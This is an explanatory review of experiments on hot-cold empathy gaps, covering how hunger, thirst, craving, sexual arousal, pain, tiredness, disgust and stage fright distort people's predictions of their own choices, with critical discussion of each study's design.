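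In both sessions the students bid between $0 and $4 for the right to eat snacks at the end of the second session. They knew whether they would be hungry then, and that they would have to stay for another 20 minutes and could eat only what they had bought. They saw 50 snacks in the first session and a different 50 in the second, so they could not repeat their earlier bids.

The bids involved real money. At the end, the experimenters picked one bid at random and drew a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the student bought the snack at that price. Otherwise there was no sale. This rule made it best for students to bid exactly what the snack was worth to them, because a higher bid might make them overpay and a lower one might make them miss a price they would have been happy to pay.

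Hunger greatly increased how much students valued the snacks. Students who were hungry when they bid and would be hungry at the time they were bidding for offered 62 cents more, on average, than students who were full when they bid and would be full at that time. Students whose state would change foresaw only part of this difference. Those who went from full to hungry raised their bids by 19 cents between sessions, and those who went from hungry to full lowered theirs by 20 cents.

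Students who were in the same state both times made about the same bids, so neither present bias nor growing familiarity with the task seems to have moved the bids. The changes in the other two groups are therefore good evidence of error in both directions. The Amsterdam results were harder to interpret because people whose hunger had not changed still changed their minds. The two experiments may have differed in this way because the Amsterdam employees had to choose between a healthy snack and a tempting one, whereas the students only had to put a price on each snack.

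The students failed to predict 19 or 20 cents of a 62-cent change, which gives an α of about 0.31, close to the rough figure of 0.37 from Amsterdam. In both experiments, people predicted roughly two-thirds of the effect of hunger.

The two gaps for snacks differ by only one cent, but each estimate has a standard error of about 8 cents, so the experiment could not reliably have detected a difference of less than about 20 cents. One gap could be twice as large as the other. The Amsterdam results are also consistent with equal gaps, because present hunger had a similar effect whether people would be hungry or full later. Fisher warns that the gaps may not be equal for addiction or sexual arousal, because hunger after a few hours without food is mild by comparison.

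The experiment also suggests what people get wrong. The students rated how tasty and how healthy each snack was, from −2 to 2, and Fisher estimated how much these ratings affected their bids. Compared with students who were full throughout, students who were hungry now and would be full later bid about 11 cents more for a snack of average taste and healthiness, rated the snacks as tastier (0.53 against 0.32), and gave taste more weight. Students who were full now and would be hungry later erred in the opposite direction, although the difference in their taste ratings could be due to chance.

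Hunger hardly changed the students' ratings of healthiness or the weight they gave to it. This is some evidence against the idea that hungry people choose chocolate for next week because they have stopped caring about their health. But healthiness had little effect on the bids even when students were full, so hunger could not have reduced its influence much.

Fisher also found that students whose baseline bids, taste ratings and weighting of taste changed most had the largest gaps. This is weaker support than it seems, because two of those three measures come from the same bids as the gap and would tend to change with it anyway.

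### Thirst and cold

In 2003, Van Boven and Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine being lost on a hike without food or water. Of those about to exercise, 61% said that thirst would bother them more than hunger, compared with 92% of those who had just exercised. In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) describe the people who had just exercised as thirsty and warm. They also cite a similar result for hunger, in which hungry people expected to be more interested in spaghetti for breakfast than did people who had just eaten.

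These answers don't show which group predicted better, because nobody was actually lost without water. The thirsty people may have been closer, since being lost without water would make anyone thirsty, but thirst after a workout is still far from the state they were asked to imagine, so they may have underestimated it too. People were also asked what would bother them, so their answers don't show what they would give up for a drink.

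Later experiments on thirst have mostly looked at how people judge others. They are relevant to self-prediction because people seem to judge others partly by imagining themselves in the same position. Van Boven and colleagues report that when Van Boven and Loewenstein asked participants to imagine the thoughts and feelings of three hikers who had lost their food in the wilderness, 79% said they had mentally changed places with the hikers.

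Bownds (2012), in *We don't project our visceral states*, describes two experiments that repeated the basic finding for cold and thirst. People standing outside in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered others, and people who had eaten salty snacks without water overestimated how much thirst bothered others. Both effects disappeared when the people being judged held opposing political views. If feeling thirsty merely brought thirst to mind, it should have affected judgments of political opponents too. The result makes more sense if people rely on their own feelings only when judging those they see as similar to themselves.

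Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, also found that thirsty people projected their thirst onto others, and did so more when they could not quench it. Several experiments therefore support the effect of thirst on judgments of others. The evidence for people's predictions about themselves is more indirect, since a person might overestimate a stranger's thirst and still predict their own quite well.

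### Smokers who forget how craving feels

In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (2008), Michael Sayette and colleagues tested whether smokers, who have plenty of experience of craving, can predict its effects. The 98 participants smoked at least ten cigarettes a day and had no interest in quitting, which matters because smokers who hope to quit might understate the appeal of a cigarette to strengthen their resolve.

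One group came to the first session after 12 hours without smoking, which the researchers checked with a breath test, and had to hold a lit cigarette without smoking it. A second group had smoked right up to the session. They held a roll of tape instead, according to Yong (2008), *Smokers underestimate nicotine cravings*. Both groups learned that they would come to the second session after 12 hours without smoking and would have to hold a lit cigarette. They named the smallest payment they would accept in that session to wait another five minutes before smoking. A third group came only to the second session, so the researchers could see how smokers with cravings valued a cigarette if they had made no earlier prediction.

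In the second session, everyone was craving and could revise their price. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting?*, nearly half of the smokers who had made their prediction without craving now asked for more money, compared with a quarter of those who had made it while craving. On average, the first group raised its price significantly, while the second lowered it slightly.

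This is much better evidence of error than the answers about the hike, because the smokers reached the state they had made predictions about. The comparison between the groups is also essential, because a quarter of the smokers who were craving both times raised their price too. Some revisions must therefore have had nothing to do with a change of state, and the difference attributable to the first session is closer to a quarter of the group than to half.

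But the groups in the first session differed in more than craving. The group that predicted while craving had just held a lit cigarette without smoking it, so they had practised the exact situation they were predicting. Yong suggests that they later asked for slightly less because they remembered how hard it had been to resist. They may have predicted better because of the craving, the recent practice, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers could put smokers through the craving session, let them smoke, and only then ask for a prediction. If those smokers still set their price too low, the lack of craving would explain the error.

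In the University of Pittsburgh's account, Loewenstein argues that people who have never smoked are even less likely to appreciate how strong craving is. That is plausible, but the experiment included no non-smokers. It also can't show whether the gap works in both directions, because no participant predicted what they would want once their craving had passed.

### Pricing an extra dose

In people receiving medication for heroin dependence, craving tends to grow as the next dose approaches, and the dose relieves it. Researchers can therefore ask them about the same future reward shortly before and shortly after a dose.

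Ariely and Loewenstein describe an experiment in which patients who had just received their medication valued an extra dose, to be given a week later, about half as highly as patients asked an hour earlier, before they had received it. The Psychologist's report on Badger and colleagues' *Altered states* (2007) adds that patients who were craving valued an immediate extra dose of the medication, buprenorphine, at $75. Badger and colleagues concluded that people with an addiction underestimate the effects of deprivation when they are not deprived.

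The valuations alone don't fully support that conclusion. An hour's difference in when someone is asked shouldn't halve the value of a dose they will get next week, so at least one of the valuations must be mistaken. The lower one is probably wrong if the patient will be craving when the extra dose arrives, but if it arrives just after their regular dose, the higher one may be wrong, which would be a hot-to-cold gap.

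Craving also affects patience. Giordano, Bickel and colleagues (2002), in *Mild opioid deprivation*, found that deprived patients gave less weight to delayed heroin and delayed money. This impatience can't easily explain why deprived patients valued a future dose more highly. If they were comparing the dose with immediate cash, greater impatience should have made them value a dose next week less.

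Impatience does make other choices under craving harder to interpret, though. Suppose a patient plans to save money and then spends it on heroin during withdrawal. They may have failed to foresee how much they would want the drug, or they may have foreseen it and still become too impatient to save. Giordano and colleagues found that deprivation affected choices about money as well as heroin. This makes the second explanation more plausible, because it suggests that craving changes more than the value of the drug.

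### Sexual arousal

In a 1997 experiment, Loewenstein, Nagin and Paternoster used photographs of nude women to arouse men, who then predicted that they would behave more aggressively on a date than unaroused men did. Ariely and Loewenstein later asked a wider range of questions and compared the same men when aroused and unaroused.

Thirty-five male students at the University of California, Berkeley, took part in the arousal experiment, answering questions in private on borrowed laptops. In the arousal sessions, the men masturbated while looking at erotic photographs, and the program accepted their answers only while they rated their arousal at 75% or more. Eleven men answered only in their ordinary state, so the main comparison uses the other 24, who answered in both states at least a day apart. The men marked each answer on a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"), with "possibly" in the middle.

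Arousal changed many of their answers considerably. When asked whether they would keep trying to have sex after a date said no, they gave an average answer of 20 when not aroused and 45 when aroused. Arousal lowered the average from 88 to 69 when the question was whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they did not know, and from 86 to 60 when it was whether they would use one even if the woman might change her mind while they went to get it.

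Their knowledge of the risks did not change. In both states, they gave an average rating of 92 to the statement that a woman can get pregnant even if the man withdraws before ejaculating. Arousal also did not significantly change their belief that a good friend could give them a sexually transmitted disease. Ariely and Loewenstein conclude that arousal changed how the men weighed the advantages and disadvantages of condoms, but not their general knowledge.

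Not all of these differences are clearly prediction errors. The men also said whether they found women's shoes erotic and whether just kissing was frustrating. A man might reasonably answer these questions according to how he feels at the moment, and if arousal changes his feelings, both answers can be correct. The questions about condoms and dates are better evidence of misprediction because they describe situations in which he would probably be aroused. If he expected that and understood how arousal would affect him, he should have given much the same answer in either state.

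Arousal might also have changed how honestly the men answered. Ariely and Loewenstein replied that harmless answers changed about as much as those most people would be ashamed of. A general tendency to say yes when aroused could also explain that pattern, but not why the men became less likely to say yes to using a condom.

The more serious limitation is that nobody observed what the men would do. Someone who is aroused and alone with a laptop may overestimate what he would do with a real person. Ariely and Loewenstein suspect that the aroused answers were more accurate, and cite the 1997 experiment and a 2002 study by Bouffard in support. But the 1997 experiment did not observe behaviour either. Getting the same result with different questions makes it more certain that answers differ between states, but does not show which answers are correct. Both experiments also studied only men, and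 Ariely and Loewenstein caution against assuming that women would respond the same way.

Twelve of the men answered the questions in their ordinary state, then while aroused, and then in their ordinary state again. Their third set of answers did not differ significantly from their first. If they were trying to predict what they would do when aroused, they seem to have learned little from answering the same questions while aroused at least a day earlier. But with only twelve men, the comparison could easily have missed a modest improvement.

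## Experiments on pain and unpleasant work

Researchers can cause pain in a laboratory, stop it within seconds and pay people to go through it again. They can therefore ask people to make binding decisions about a hot state, which the experiments on arousal and thirst did not do. Tedious work has the same advantage, and people can do it for weeks, long enough to learn well what it is like.

### Thirty seconds in ice water

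In *Enduring Pain for Money*, Read and Loewenstein (1999) used a bucket of water at about 2°C. They recruited 82 students and staff at the University of Illinois and paid each $10, with a chance of up to $5 more. Four of the five groups held their right hand in the water for 30 seconds while unscrewing a nut from a bolt and screwing it back on, which kept the water moving and therefore cold. The fifth group saw the bucket and heard what the others had to do, but never touched the water.

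Everyone then answered yes or no to 15 offers, each combining $1, $3 or $5 with one, three, five, seven or nine minutes in the water. Even the shortest immersion was twice as long as the sample. A week later, they would draw one of the offers at random. If they had said yes to it, they would put their hand in for that long and collect the money, but if they pulled it out early, they would get only the basic $10.

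Read and Loewenstein counted the offers each person accepted to measure willingness to accept pain, meaning how much of a painful experience someone agrees to undergo for a given payment. They wanted a measure with real consequences, partly because people can base their ratings of past pain on general beliefs about it. In one study they cite, women's daily records showed little or no extra distress during menstruation, but the women later remembered more distress at that time, in line with common belief.

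People who had only heard about the water accepted 9.9 offers on average, while those who had felt it accepted 4.2. But the two groups rated the pain almost identically. On seven-point scales, people who had only heard about the water gave average ratings of 3.1 for intensity and 3.2 for distress, while those who had felt it gave 2.8 and 2.9.

The paper describes the rating scales in two conflicting ways. According to the method section, 7 meant the most intense or distressing pain, but according to notes on the results, lower numbers mean more pain. The notes are probably right, because Read and Loewenstein report the most distress in the group that accepted the fewest offers, and that group had the lowest average rating. If they are, both groups thought the water fairly painful, and the inexperienced group expected slightly less pain. Either way, the groups differed by only 0.3 of a point.

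Read and Loewenstein's result suggests that a person can describe a pain correctly and still give it too little weight when making a choice, as the patient who declined a sedative may have done.

### Whether people lacked the feeling or the facts

The inexperienced group may simply not have known how much ice water hurts. Read and Loewenstein chose ice water because it usually hurts more than people expect, and they predicted that this group would underestimate the pain. People can misjudge an unfamiliar food in the same way without any empathy gap.

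The matching ratings are only weak evidence against this objection. In *Improving numerical measures of human feelings*, Garagnani, Schweinhardt and colleagues (2025) describe the usual pain scales as inaccurate and hard to compare between people. Their co-author Carlos Alós-Ferrer adds in AlphaGalileo's *How much does it hurt?* that one person's three might be another's five, and that the numbers can shift with experience. Someone whose idea of painful cold is a snowball in a bare hand could expect much less pain than someone who has just used the bucket, yet give the same rating.

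Garagnani and colleagues exposed more than 300 volunteers to mild pain and asked them either to rate it or to say how much money they would accept to go through it again. The amounts of money distinguished more clearly between levels of pain than the ratings did, and reflected the effect of a pain-relief cream more consistently. This supports Read and Loewenstein's decision to rely on offers, but it also makes the equal ratings less convincing, since ratings can miss real differences in pain. The newer experiments don't test prediction, because people priced a pain they had already felt. AlphaGalileo also describes their willingness to accept the money as "theoretical".

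Another problem with the ice-water comparison is that people risked little by accepting. They could take their hand out at any time and lose only the extra payment. Someone who didn't know whether they could stand five minutes might sensibly accept and find out, whereas someone who had felt the water already had a better idea. The inexperienced group could therefore have accepted more offers without being more confident of lasting five minutes.

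Among people who had felt the water beforehand and later drew an offer they had accepted, all but one kept their hand in for the agreed time. Read and Loewenstein don't report how many people in the inexperienced group did so. If most of that group gave up early, they had either overestimated themselves or knowingly taken a chance, and we could tell which only if they had predicted beforehand how long they would last.

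Researchers can make sure everyone knows what a pain feels like by giving them a sample before asking what they would pay to avoid it. Ivo Vlaev and colleagues at University College London did this with electric shocks, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering*. They gave volunteers some money and one shock, then asked how much they would pay to avoid 15 more of the same strength. This method cannot reveal an empathy gap on its own, because everyone has just felt a shock. An experimenter also needs people who felt the same pain some time ago, and Read and Loewenstein included such a comparison among their other four groups.

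### What people forget in a week

Half of the people who felt the ice water answered the offers immediately, and the other half a week later. Read and Loewenstein also varied what people paid attention to while their hand was in the water. They told some that the study was about how people perceive and remember cold. They told the others it was about manual dexterity, asked them about their hobbies, and conspicuously counted how many times they tightened and loosened the nut.

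This design came from a theory by the psychologist Howard Leventhal, who divided pain into a sensation and an emotional response to it. In his experiments, people who attended to the sensation of ice-cold water felt less distress than people who tried to distract themselves. He proposed that distraction takes attention away from the sensation but leaves the distress. Read and Loewenstein reasoned that people can store a description of a sensation but can't relive an emotion. They therefore expected distracted people to refuse most offers at first and accept more a week later, and they expected people who attended to the sensation to change little.

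| Experience of the water | When they first answered | Offers accepted a week ahead | Offers accepted on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended to the cold | Immediately | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Attended to the cold | A week later | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Distracted | Immediately | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Distracted | A week later | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Only heard about it | Without feeling it | 9.9 | 8.1 |

The answers followed the predicted pattern. Distracted people accepted 2.6 offers if they answered at once and 5.6 if they answered a week later. Among people who attended to the cold, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance.

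The difference between the distracted groups is better evidence of an empathy gap than the comparison with people who had never felt the water, because both groups had felt the same cold for the same time under the same instructions. Both were also deciding about an immersion one week away, so present bias can't explain the difference.

If lower numbers do mean more pain, distracted people also remembered the water as less distressing after a week (3.7, against 2.1 immediately afterwards). Their ratings of its intensity, 3.1 and 2.7, did not differ reliably. They seem to have remembered how strong the sensation was but not how much it had upset them. This fits Loewenstein's account of memory, but it differs slightly from describing a pain correctly and then giving it too little weight, because part of their description had also become less accurate.

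The groups were small. Judging by the paper's statistical tests, 17 distracted people answered at once and 20 answered a week later. The result also depends on what people focused on, so it doesn't show that everyone forgets how bad pain is within a week. Still, Read and Loewenstein predicted the pattern from a theory, which makes it more credible than if they had only noticed it in the data.

The table also shows roughly how much the loss of feeling could explain. People who had just felt the water accepted 2.6 offers, and those who had never felt it accepted 9.9. After a week, the number accepted by distracted people had risen about two-fifths of the way from the first figure to the second. More than half of the difference may therefore come from other causes, such as not knowing how the water feels or being willing to try it and give up. A longer wait might have brought more forgetting.

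Based on this result, Read and Loewenstein suggested, without testing the idea, that people recovering from addiction might do better to attend to the sensation of craving than to distract themselves. The craving should then distress them less, and they should remember it well enough to avoid situations that bring it on. Patients who can't avoid a painful medical procedure might do better to distract themselves, since an accurate memory of the pain could lead them to put off further treatment.

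### When the immersion is about to happen

When people came back for the draw, the experimenters unexpectedly let them answer all 15 offers again, and they accepted an average of 0.63 fewer offers than before. Read and Loewenstein attribute the drop to immediacy, since any pain would now come within minutes instead of a week later.

That explanation is close to present bias. The drop is not good evidence of an empathy gap for pain, because nobody was in pain when they revised their answers. Some may have been dreading the water, which is also a hot state, but Read and Loewenstein did not measure dread.

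The change also differed greatly between groups. People who had only heard about the water went from accepting 9.9 offers to 8.1, while those who had felt it went from 4.2 to 3.9. The first group accounts for about half of the total drop, although the statistical tests imply that it had only 14 people. The distracted people who had first answered just after taking their hand out of the bucket accepted more offers than before, but the increase was only marginally significant. Read and Loewenstein think these people had forgotten enough of the distress in a week to outweigh the effect of immediacy.

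People also tended to repeat their earlier answers. Just over half accepted the same number of offers as before, and another quarter changed by only one. A week after the immersion, distracted people who had already answered once accepted 3.1 offers, while those answering for the first time accepted 5.6. Immediacy may explain some of this difference, since only the first group was deciding about pain that same day. But the difference is several times larger than the usual drop in accepted offers on the day, so the earlier answers probably kept people from changing more, as earlier predictions may have done in the coffee-mug experiment.

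The random draw may also have reduced the drop, because each offer had only a one-in-fifteen chance of counting. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to split thirty to fifty minutes of tasks across two weeks, once two days before the workday and again when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when their choice was certain to count. If the same holds for pain, people might have refused many more offers had each one been certain to count.

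### Rejection and harsh interrogation

People seem to make a similar mistake about the pain of being left out. Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain* (2011) describes five experiments by Nordgren, Kasia Banas and Geoff MacDonald. Participants played Cyberball, a computer ball-tossing game, with two computer-controlled players they thought were people. Some participants received a third of the passes and others only a tenth.

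In the first experiment, participants then rated how they would feel after five unpleasant events. Two involved rejection, such as hearing about a party they had not been invited to, and the rest involved disappointment, anger and fear. Participants the other players had ignored expected to feel worse after the rejections than everyone else did, but rated the other events similarly.

The players who got few passes might have expected rejection to hurt more just because they were in a bad mood. To test this, the second experiment included people who played a fair game and then heard that it had been a test of memory and intelligence, on which they had scored below average. This did not make them expect rejection to hurt more. The effect seems to depend on feeling the same kind of pain that is being judged. Similarly, hunger in the snack experiments changed ratings of taste but hardly changed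 ratings of healthiness.

As with the stranded hikers, ratings of imagined events can't show which group was right. Someone who has just been snubbed may exaggerate how much the next snub would hurt. Another experiment came closer to an answer by having participants rate their mood right after the game and try to recall it a week later. People who had received their share of passes remembered their mood accurately, while people left out of the game remembered it as better than it had been.

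This resembles what happened to distracted people in the ice-water experiment. General forgetfulness is an unlikely explanation, because the other players remembered accurately. But the experimenters asked only about mood, so we don't know whether the ignored players would have agreed more readily to another round, or how much they would have wanted to be paid for it.

Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein applied the same idea to harsh interrogation in another set of experiments, published in 2011. When people judged an interrogation method while feeling a mild version of the pain it causes, they were more likely to call it torture than people who felt no pain. The researchers concluded that people who are not in pain underestimate the effects of such methods. This resembles Loewenstein's point about victims of Stalin's terror who could no longer understand their own confessions.

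Pain may also change moral judgments directly. *Experiencing Physical Pain Leads to More Sympathetic Moral Judgments* reports an experiment in which people in pain from ice rated their own empathy higher and made more sympathetic moral judgments. Someone with a hand in ice water might therefore condemn an interrogator out of greater sympathy, without better understanding how much the prisoner suffers. This explanation fits the Cyberball results less well, because the effect there was limited to rejection and people were rating their own reactions. The interrogation studies are in any case weaker evidence about self-prediction, because nobody had to predict what they would say or do under interrogation.

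### Tedious work, before and after doing some

Tiredness is much milder than the pain of ice water, but its effect on predictions is easier to separate from the effect of not knowing what a task is like. Participants in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* did transcription work over seven weeks, so almost all of them must have known what it was like after the first few sessions.

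Participants chose how much work to do now or later and predicted what they would choose when the time came. They made some decisions before doing any tasks and others right afterwards, so Augenblick and Rabin could vary the date of the work and participants' tiredness independently.

Going by the experiment's averages, someone who would agree while fresh to do 50 tasks next Thursday would choose only 44 or 45 if the work had to start at once. They are equally fresh in both cases, so the reduction reflects present bias. If they had just finished a batch of transcription when deciding about next Thursday, they would agree to between 44 and 48 tasks. Projection bias can explain this second reduction, but present bias can't, because the work is equally far away whether they decide before or after transcribing.

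Tired people who choose less work for the same day aren't necessarily making a mistake, because they will start that work tired. Choosing less for a later date is better evidence of a mistake, since the tiredness will have passed by then. But the mistake could be that tired people choose too little work for a day when they will start fresh, or that fresh people choose too much because they forget that they will tire.

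Comparing predictions with later choices tests how well people foresee their own impatience. Augenblick and Rabin conclude in their published paper that participants understood at most 24% of their present bias. Researchers who recorded only predictions and choices could easily mistake this lack of foresight for an empathy gap about tiredness.

The effect of having just worked is small compared with the ice-water results, where distracted people accepted more than twice as many offers after a week. A smaller error is unsurprising because typing for a while changes how people feel much less than ice water does. The error can still matter when people make commitments while rested. Kaufmann gives the example of agreeing to grade exams for a course, which is harder to abandon than an evening of private study.

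Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, criticise Augenblick and Rabin for assuming, when they estimated people's foresight, that people are as present-biased about money as about effort and equally aware of both biases. Cerrone and colleagues dropped this assumption by paying everyone on the last of three days, so that both the work and the money were immediate that day. They found present bias for effort but almost none, on average, for money.

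Cerrone and colleagues' criticism doesn't explain why Augenblick and Rabin found so little foresight. When Cerrone and colleagues applied the old assumption to their own data, people looked more aware of their bias. Augenblick and Rabin also reminded participants of their predictions before the final choices, which could have led participants to match them for the sake of consistency. Both the assumption and the reminders should therefore have exaggerated people's foresight. The results may differ for other reasons, for example because Cerrone's participants predicted only one day ahead.

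The newer experiment also asked for predictions when people were likely to be tired. Each day, people chose how much to work while still fresh, did the tasks, and then predicted their later choices. The tasks involved copying strings of characters and retyping after every mistake, and a single decision could commit someone to as many as 91 tasks. People who had just finished might well predict that they would choose less work than they actually chose later, when fresh. This would lower all their predictions, so the effect should largely cancel out when the researchers compare predictions about same-day work with predictions about later work. It matters more for judging how accurate the individual predictions were.

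Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Failures in Forecasting*, directly varied how tired people were, but asked them to predict other people's willingness to work, not their own. Workers on a tedious task stated how willing they were to continue. According to *An Experiment on Interpersonal Projection Bias*, another account of this research, half of them had done five tasks by then and half had done twenty. Those who had done twenty were less willing to continue. A separate group, who had also done either five or twenty tasks, then guessed how willing the first group was.

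Their guesses were accurate on average when they were as tired as the workers, but otherwise leaned towards how they felt themselves. A lack of information is unlikely to explain this, because those who had done twenty tasks had been fresh only a short time before and still could not set their tiredness aside. If people judge others partly by imagining themselves in the same position, they probably make a similar mistake when they decide at the end of a long day how much to take on next week.

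## Experiments that compare imagined choices with real ones

A choice with real consequences can produce a strong feeling. Someone who may have to eat pigs' feet at the end of the hour may already feel disgusted, while someone who only imagines it may feel little. Researchers can therefore look for an empathy gap by asking the same question twice, once hypothetically and once for real. This method is useful for feelings such as embarrassment, which are harder to switch on and off than pain.

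Imagined and real choices differ in more than how people feel when they make them. People may think less carefully when their answer has no consequences, or give an answer that makes them look good. A written description may also leave out something that would matter to them when they face the real choice. A difference between imagined and real choices is good evidence of an empathy gap only if these other factors explain it poorly.

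### Paying to avoid unpleasant food

In *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, Min Kang and Colin Camerer scanned the brains of 27 people while showing them pictures of 50 foods, including pigs' feet, canned oysters and a large dollop of wasabi. Participants bid from $0 to $4, in whole dollars, to avoid eating each food. They bid on all 50 foods twice. The first time, they imagined that their bids counted. The second time, they had $5 to spend and knew that one of their bids would count.

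At the end, the computer picked one food at random and drew a price between $0 and $4. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and did not have to eat the food, while everyone else paid nothing and had to eat two or three spoonfuls. For example, someone who bid $2 to avoid the pigs' feet would pay $1 if the price was $1, but would have to eat them if the price was $3. As in the snack experiment, people did best by bidding what avoiding the food was worth to them.

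The average bid to avoid eating a food rose from $1.63 when the choice was imagined to $1.92 when it was real, an increase of about 18%. People mostly wanted to avoid the same foods both times, but they offered more when they might really have to eat them. They could withdraw at any time and keep what they had earned, which should have made high bids less necessary, but everyone who had to eat something did so.

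Here people said they would pay less than they really did. This is unusual, because people who want a product typically say they would pay more for it than they really do. Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay in a binding choice.

### Two feelings that push bids in opposite directions

Kang and Camerer explain the reversal with a short formula. Let w be the amount a person will pay to avoid a food, x the pain of paying and y the disgust of eating it:

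w = f(x, y)

fₓ is the change in w when paying becomes slightly more painful, and f_y is the change in w when the food becomes slightly more disgusting. fₓ is negative because people pay less when paying hurts more, and f_y is positive because they pay more to avoid a worse food.

Now let dx, dy and dw be the imagined value minus the real one for each quantity. The difference between imagined and real bids is then approximately

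dw = fₓ dx + f_y dy

If people underestimate both feelings when they imagine the choice, dx and dy are both negative. The first term is then positive, because it is the product of two negative numbers, and the second is negative. So underestimating the pain of paying makes the imagined bid too high, and underestimating disgust makes it too low.

If the first error adds 20 cents to someone's imagined bid and the second takes off 49 cents, the imagined bid is 29 cents too low, which is the average difference in the experiment. If the sizes were swapped, it would be 29 cents too high. If both errors were the same size, imagined and real bids would match even though the person had misjudged both feelings. Finding no hypothetical bias therefore doesn't show that people can predict how they will feel.

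With desirable goods, people are likely to expect too much enjoyment from the product and too little pain from paying, and both errors make the imagined price too high. With unpleasant food, the two errors have opposite effects on the price, so the experiment can show which is larger. The error about disgust was larger. Kang and Camerer had thought this most likely because they expected people to underestimate a bodily reaction more than the loss of some money.

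The result counts against a popular explanation of hypothetical bias, that people mainly fail to take imaginary spending seriously. If that were the largest error here, people would have offered too much to avoid the food. It may still be one of the errors. The experiment measured only the bids, so it shows which error was larger but not how large either one was.

People's ratings of the foods allow a partial check of Kang and Camerer's account. After the scan, people rated each food from −3 (very disgusting) to 3 (very appetising). Based on the reported trend lines, real bids would exceed imagined ones by about 43 cents for a food with the worst possible rating and by 22 cents for a neutral one. The difference grows with disgust, as the account predicts. But people feel little disgust for a neutral food, so they have little to underestimate, and something else may explain part of the increase.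 This evidence is rough because a food with a neutral average rating may still disgust some people.

### Why the order of the bids matters

One possible cause is the order of the two rounds, because everyone made the imagined bids first. Kang and Camerer chose this order because they worried that people who had just bid for real would no longer treat an imagined choice as they would in ordinary life. But if bids tend to rise in a second round for any other reason, this design would make the rise look like an effect of real consequences.

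They defend the choice with three arguments. Seeing the same foods again should encourage people to repeat their earlier bids, which would hide a difference rather than create one. If people's brains had got used to the pictures, brain activity should have become less sensitive to the value of the foods, but it became more sensitive. And in Kang's earlier experiments with consumer products, real and imagined choices differed whichever came first.

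These arguments make some problems with the order of the rounds less likely, but they don't address the most obvious one, that people's disgust may have built up by the second round, after about 12 minutes of thinking about eating unpleasant food. Just before that round, they also had to consent again to eating the food, which may have made them think harder about how bad it would be. The experiments with consumer products can't rule this out, since most products aren't disgusting.

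A comparison group that made imagined bids twice would show how much bids rise without real consequences. Separate groups for imagined and real bids would avoid the problem. Kang and Camerer expect that separate groups would show a larger difference, because people could not repeat their earlier bids. They may be right, but until someone runs that experiment, the 29-cent estimate could be too high or too low.

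### What the brain scans add

Kang and Camerer used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They expected real choices to produce more activity in the amygdala, which responds to threats, and in the insula, which is involved in disgust. If these reactions made people bid more, the scans would support the idea that real choices are hot and imagined ones are cold.

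In Kang and Camerer's experiment, the brain was more active overall during the imagined bids, perhaps because people had got used to the pictures by the second round, when the bids were real. The clearest difference was that the amygdala, the insula and some areas that respond to value were more active when people bid less in real choices. Activity in the areas that Kang and Camerer examined more closely showed no such trend during imagined choices.

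This makes sense for the brain areas that respond to value, because people bid less to avoid foods they mind less. It is harder to explain for the amygdala and insula, which we might expect to react most to the worst foods. Kang and Camerer write that the opposite result would not have surprised them either.

Kang and Camerer suggest that the amygdala was responding more to the prospect of having to eat the food than to the food itself. Under the auction rule, someone who bid $4 was certain to avoid the food, while someone who bid $0 had a four-in-five chance of having to eat it if the computer picked that food. A low bid therefore gave people more reason to worry in the real round. Kang and Camerer propose testing this by announcing the price immediately after each bid. If they are right, the amygdala should react strongly when someone bids $3 and learns that the price is $4.

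If this explanation is correct, the low bid would have come first and caused the reaction, so the scans don't show that stronger disgust made people bid more. The scans suggest that people treated real choices differently from imagined ones, but the amygdala and insula are active in many situations, so researchers can't tell from their activity what someone felt. The increase in the bids is better evidence of an empathy gap than the scans are.

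### Dancing and miming for money

Experiments on stage fright avoid the problem of order by giving imagined and real choices to different people. In *The illusion of courage in social predictions*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005) asked 270 students in a large lecture class whether they would accept $5 to dance alone on stage for a minute to Rick James's "Super Freak". Half, chosen at random, knew that they might really have to dance if they agreed. The other half answered hypothetically. Everyone also named the smallest payment they would accept.

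In the hypothetical group, 31% of students said they would dance for $5, but only 8% of those facing a real performance agreed to. The average asking price was $21 in the first group and $53 in the second. The instructions pointed out that nobody would notice if students declined, so they had no need to agree just to avoid looking timid.

The same researchers ran a similar experiment with miming, in which students might have to act out a blender, a stapler or a willow tree. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2010), in *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions*, later offered smaller classes $2 to dance for three minutes to James Brown's "Sex Machine". The pattern was the same each time:

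| Performance | Payment offered | Agreed when imagined | Agreed when real | Asking price when imagined | Asking price when real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miming | $5 | 31% | 15% | $11 | $20 |
| Dancing for one minute | $5 | 31% | 8% | $21 | $53 |
| Dancing for three minutes | $2 | 33% | 3% | $9 | $33 |

The asking prices are averages calculated so that a few very large demands don't dominate them. By this measure, people facing a real performance asked for roughly two to four times as much money as people who imagined one.

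In the 2005 dancing experiment, students also rated how much they had thought about the $5 and about how others would judge them. The group facing a real performance thought less about the money. They thought only slightly more about being judged, and that difference could be due to chance. This fits the idea that a strong feeling makes people think less about other considerations.

### Changing people's feelings before they predict

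If people overestimate their courage because they are calm when they predict, making them less calm should change their predictions. Van Boven and colleagues tested this with 61 students, who could earn $2 by telling the class a funny story five days later. All watched an 82-second clip from the horror film *The Shining*. Thirty students decided just before the clip whether to tell a story, and 31 decided just after it.

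A third of those who decided before the clip agreed to tell a story, compared with 6% of those who decided after it. Five days later, the researchers let everyone choose again. In the first group, six of the ten who had agreed backed out, and nobody who had declined changed their mind. In the second group, both students who had agreed backed out. The second group, frightened by the clip, had made better predictions on average, but so few of them had agreed that few could have been overconfident.

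Present bias could explain why students backed out, if the embarrassment was immediate but they would spend the $2 later. It can't explain the effect of the film, because both groups made their first decision on the same day about the same future event.

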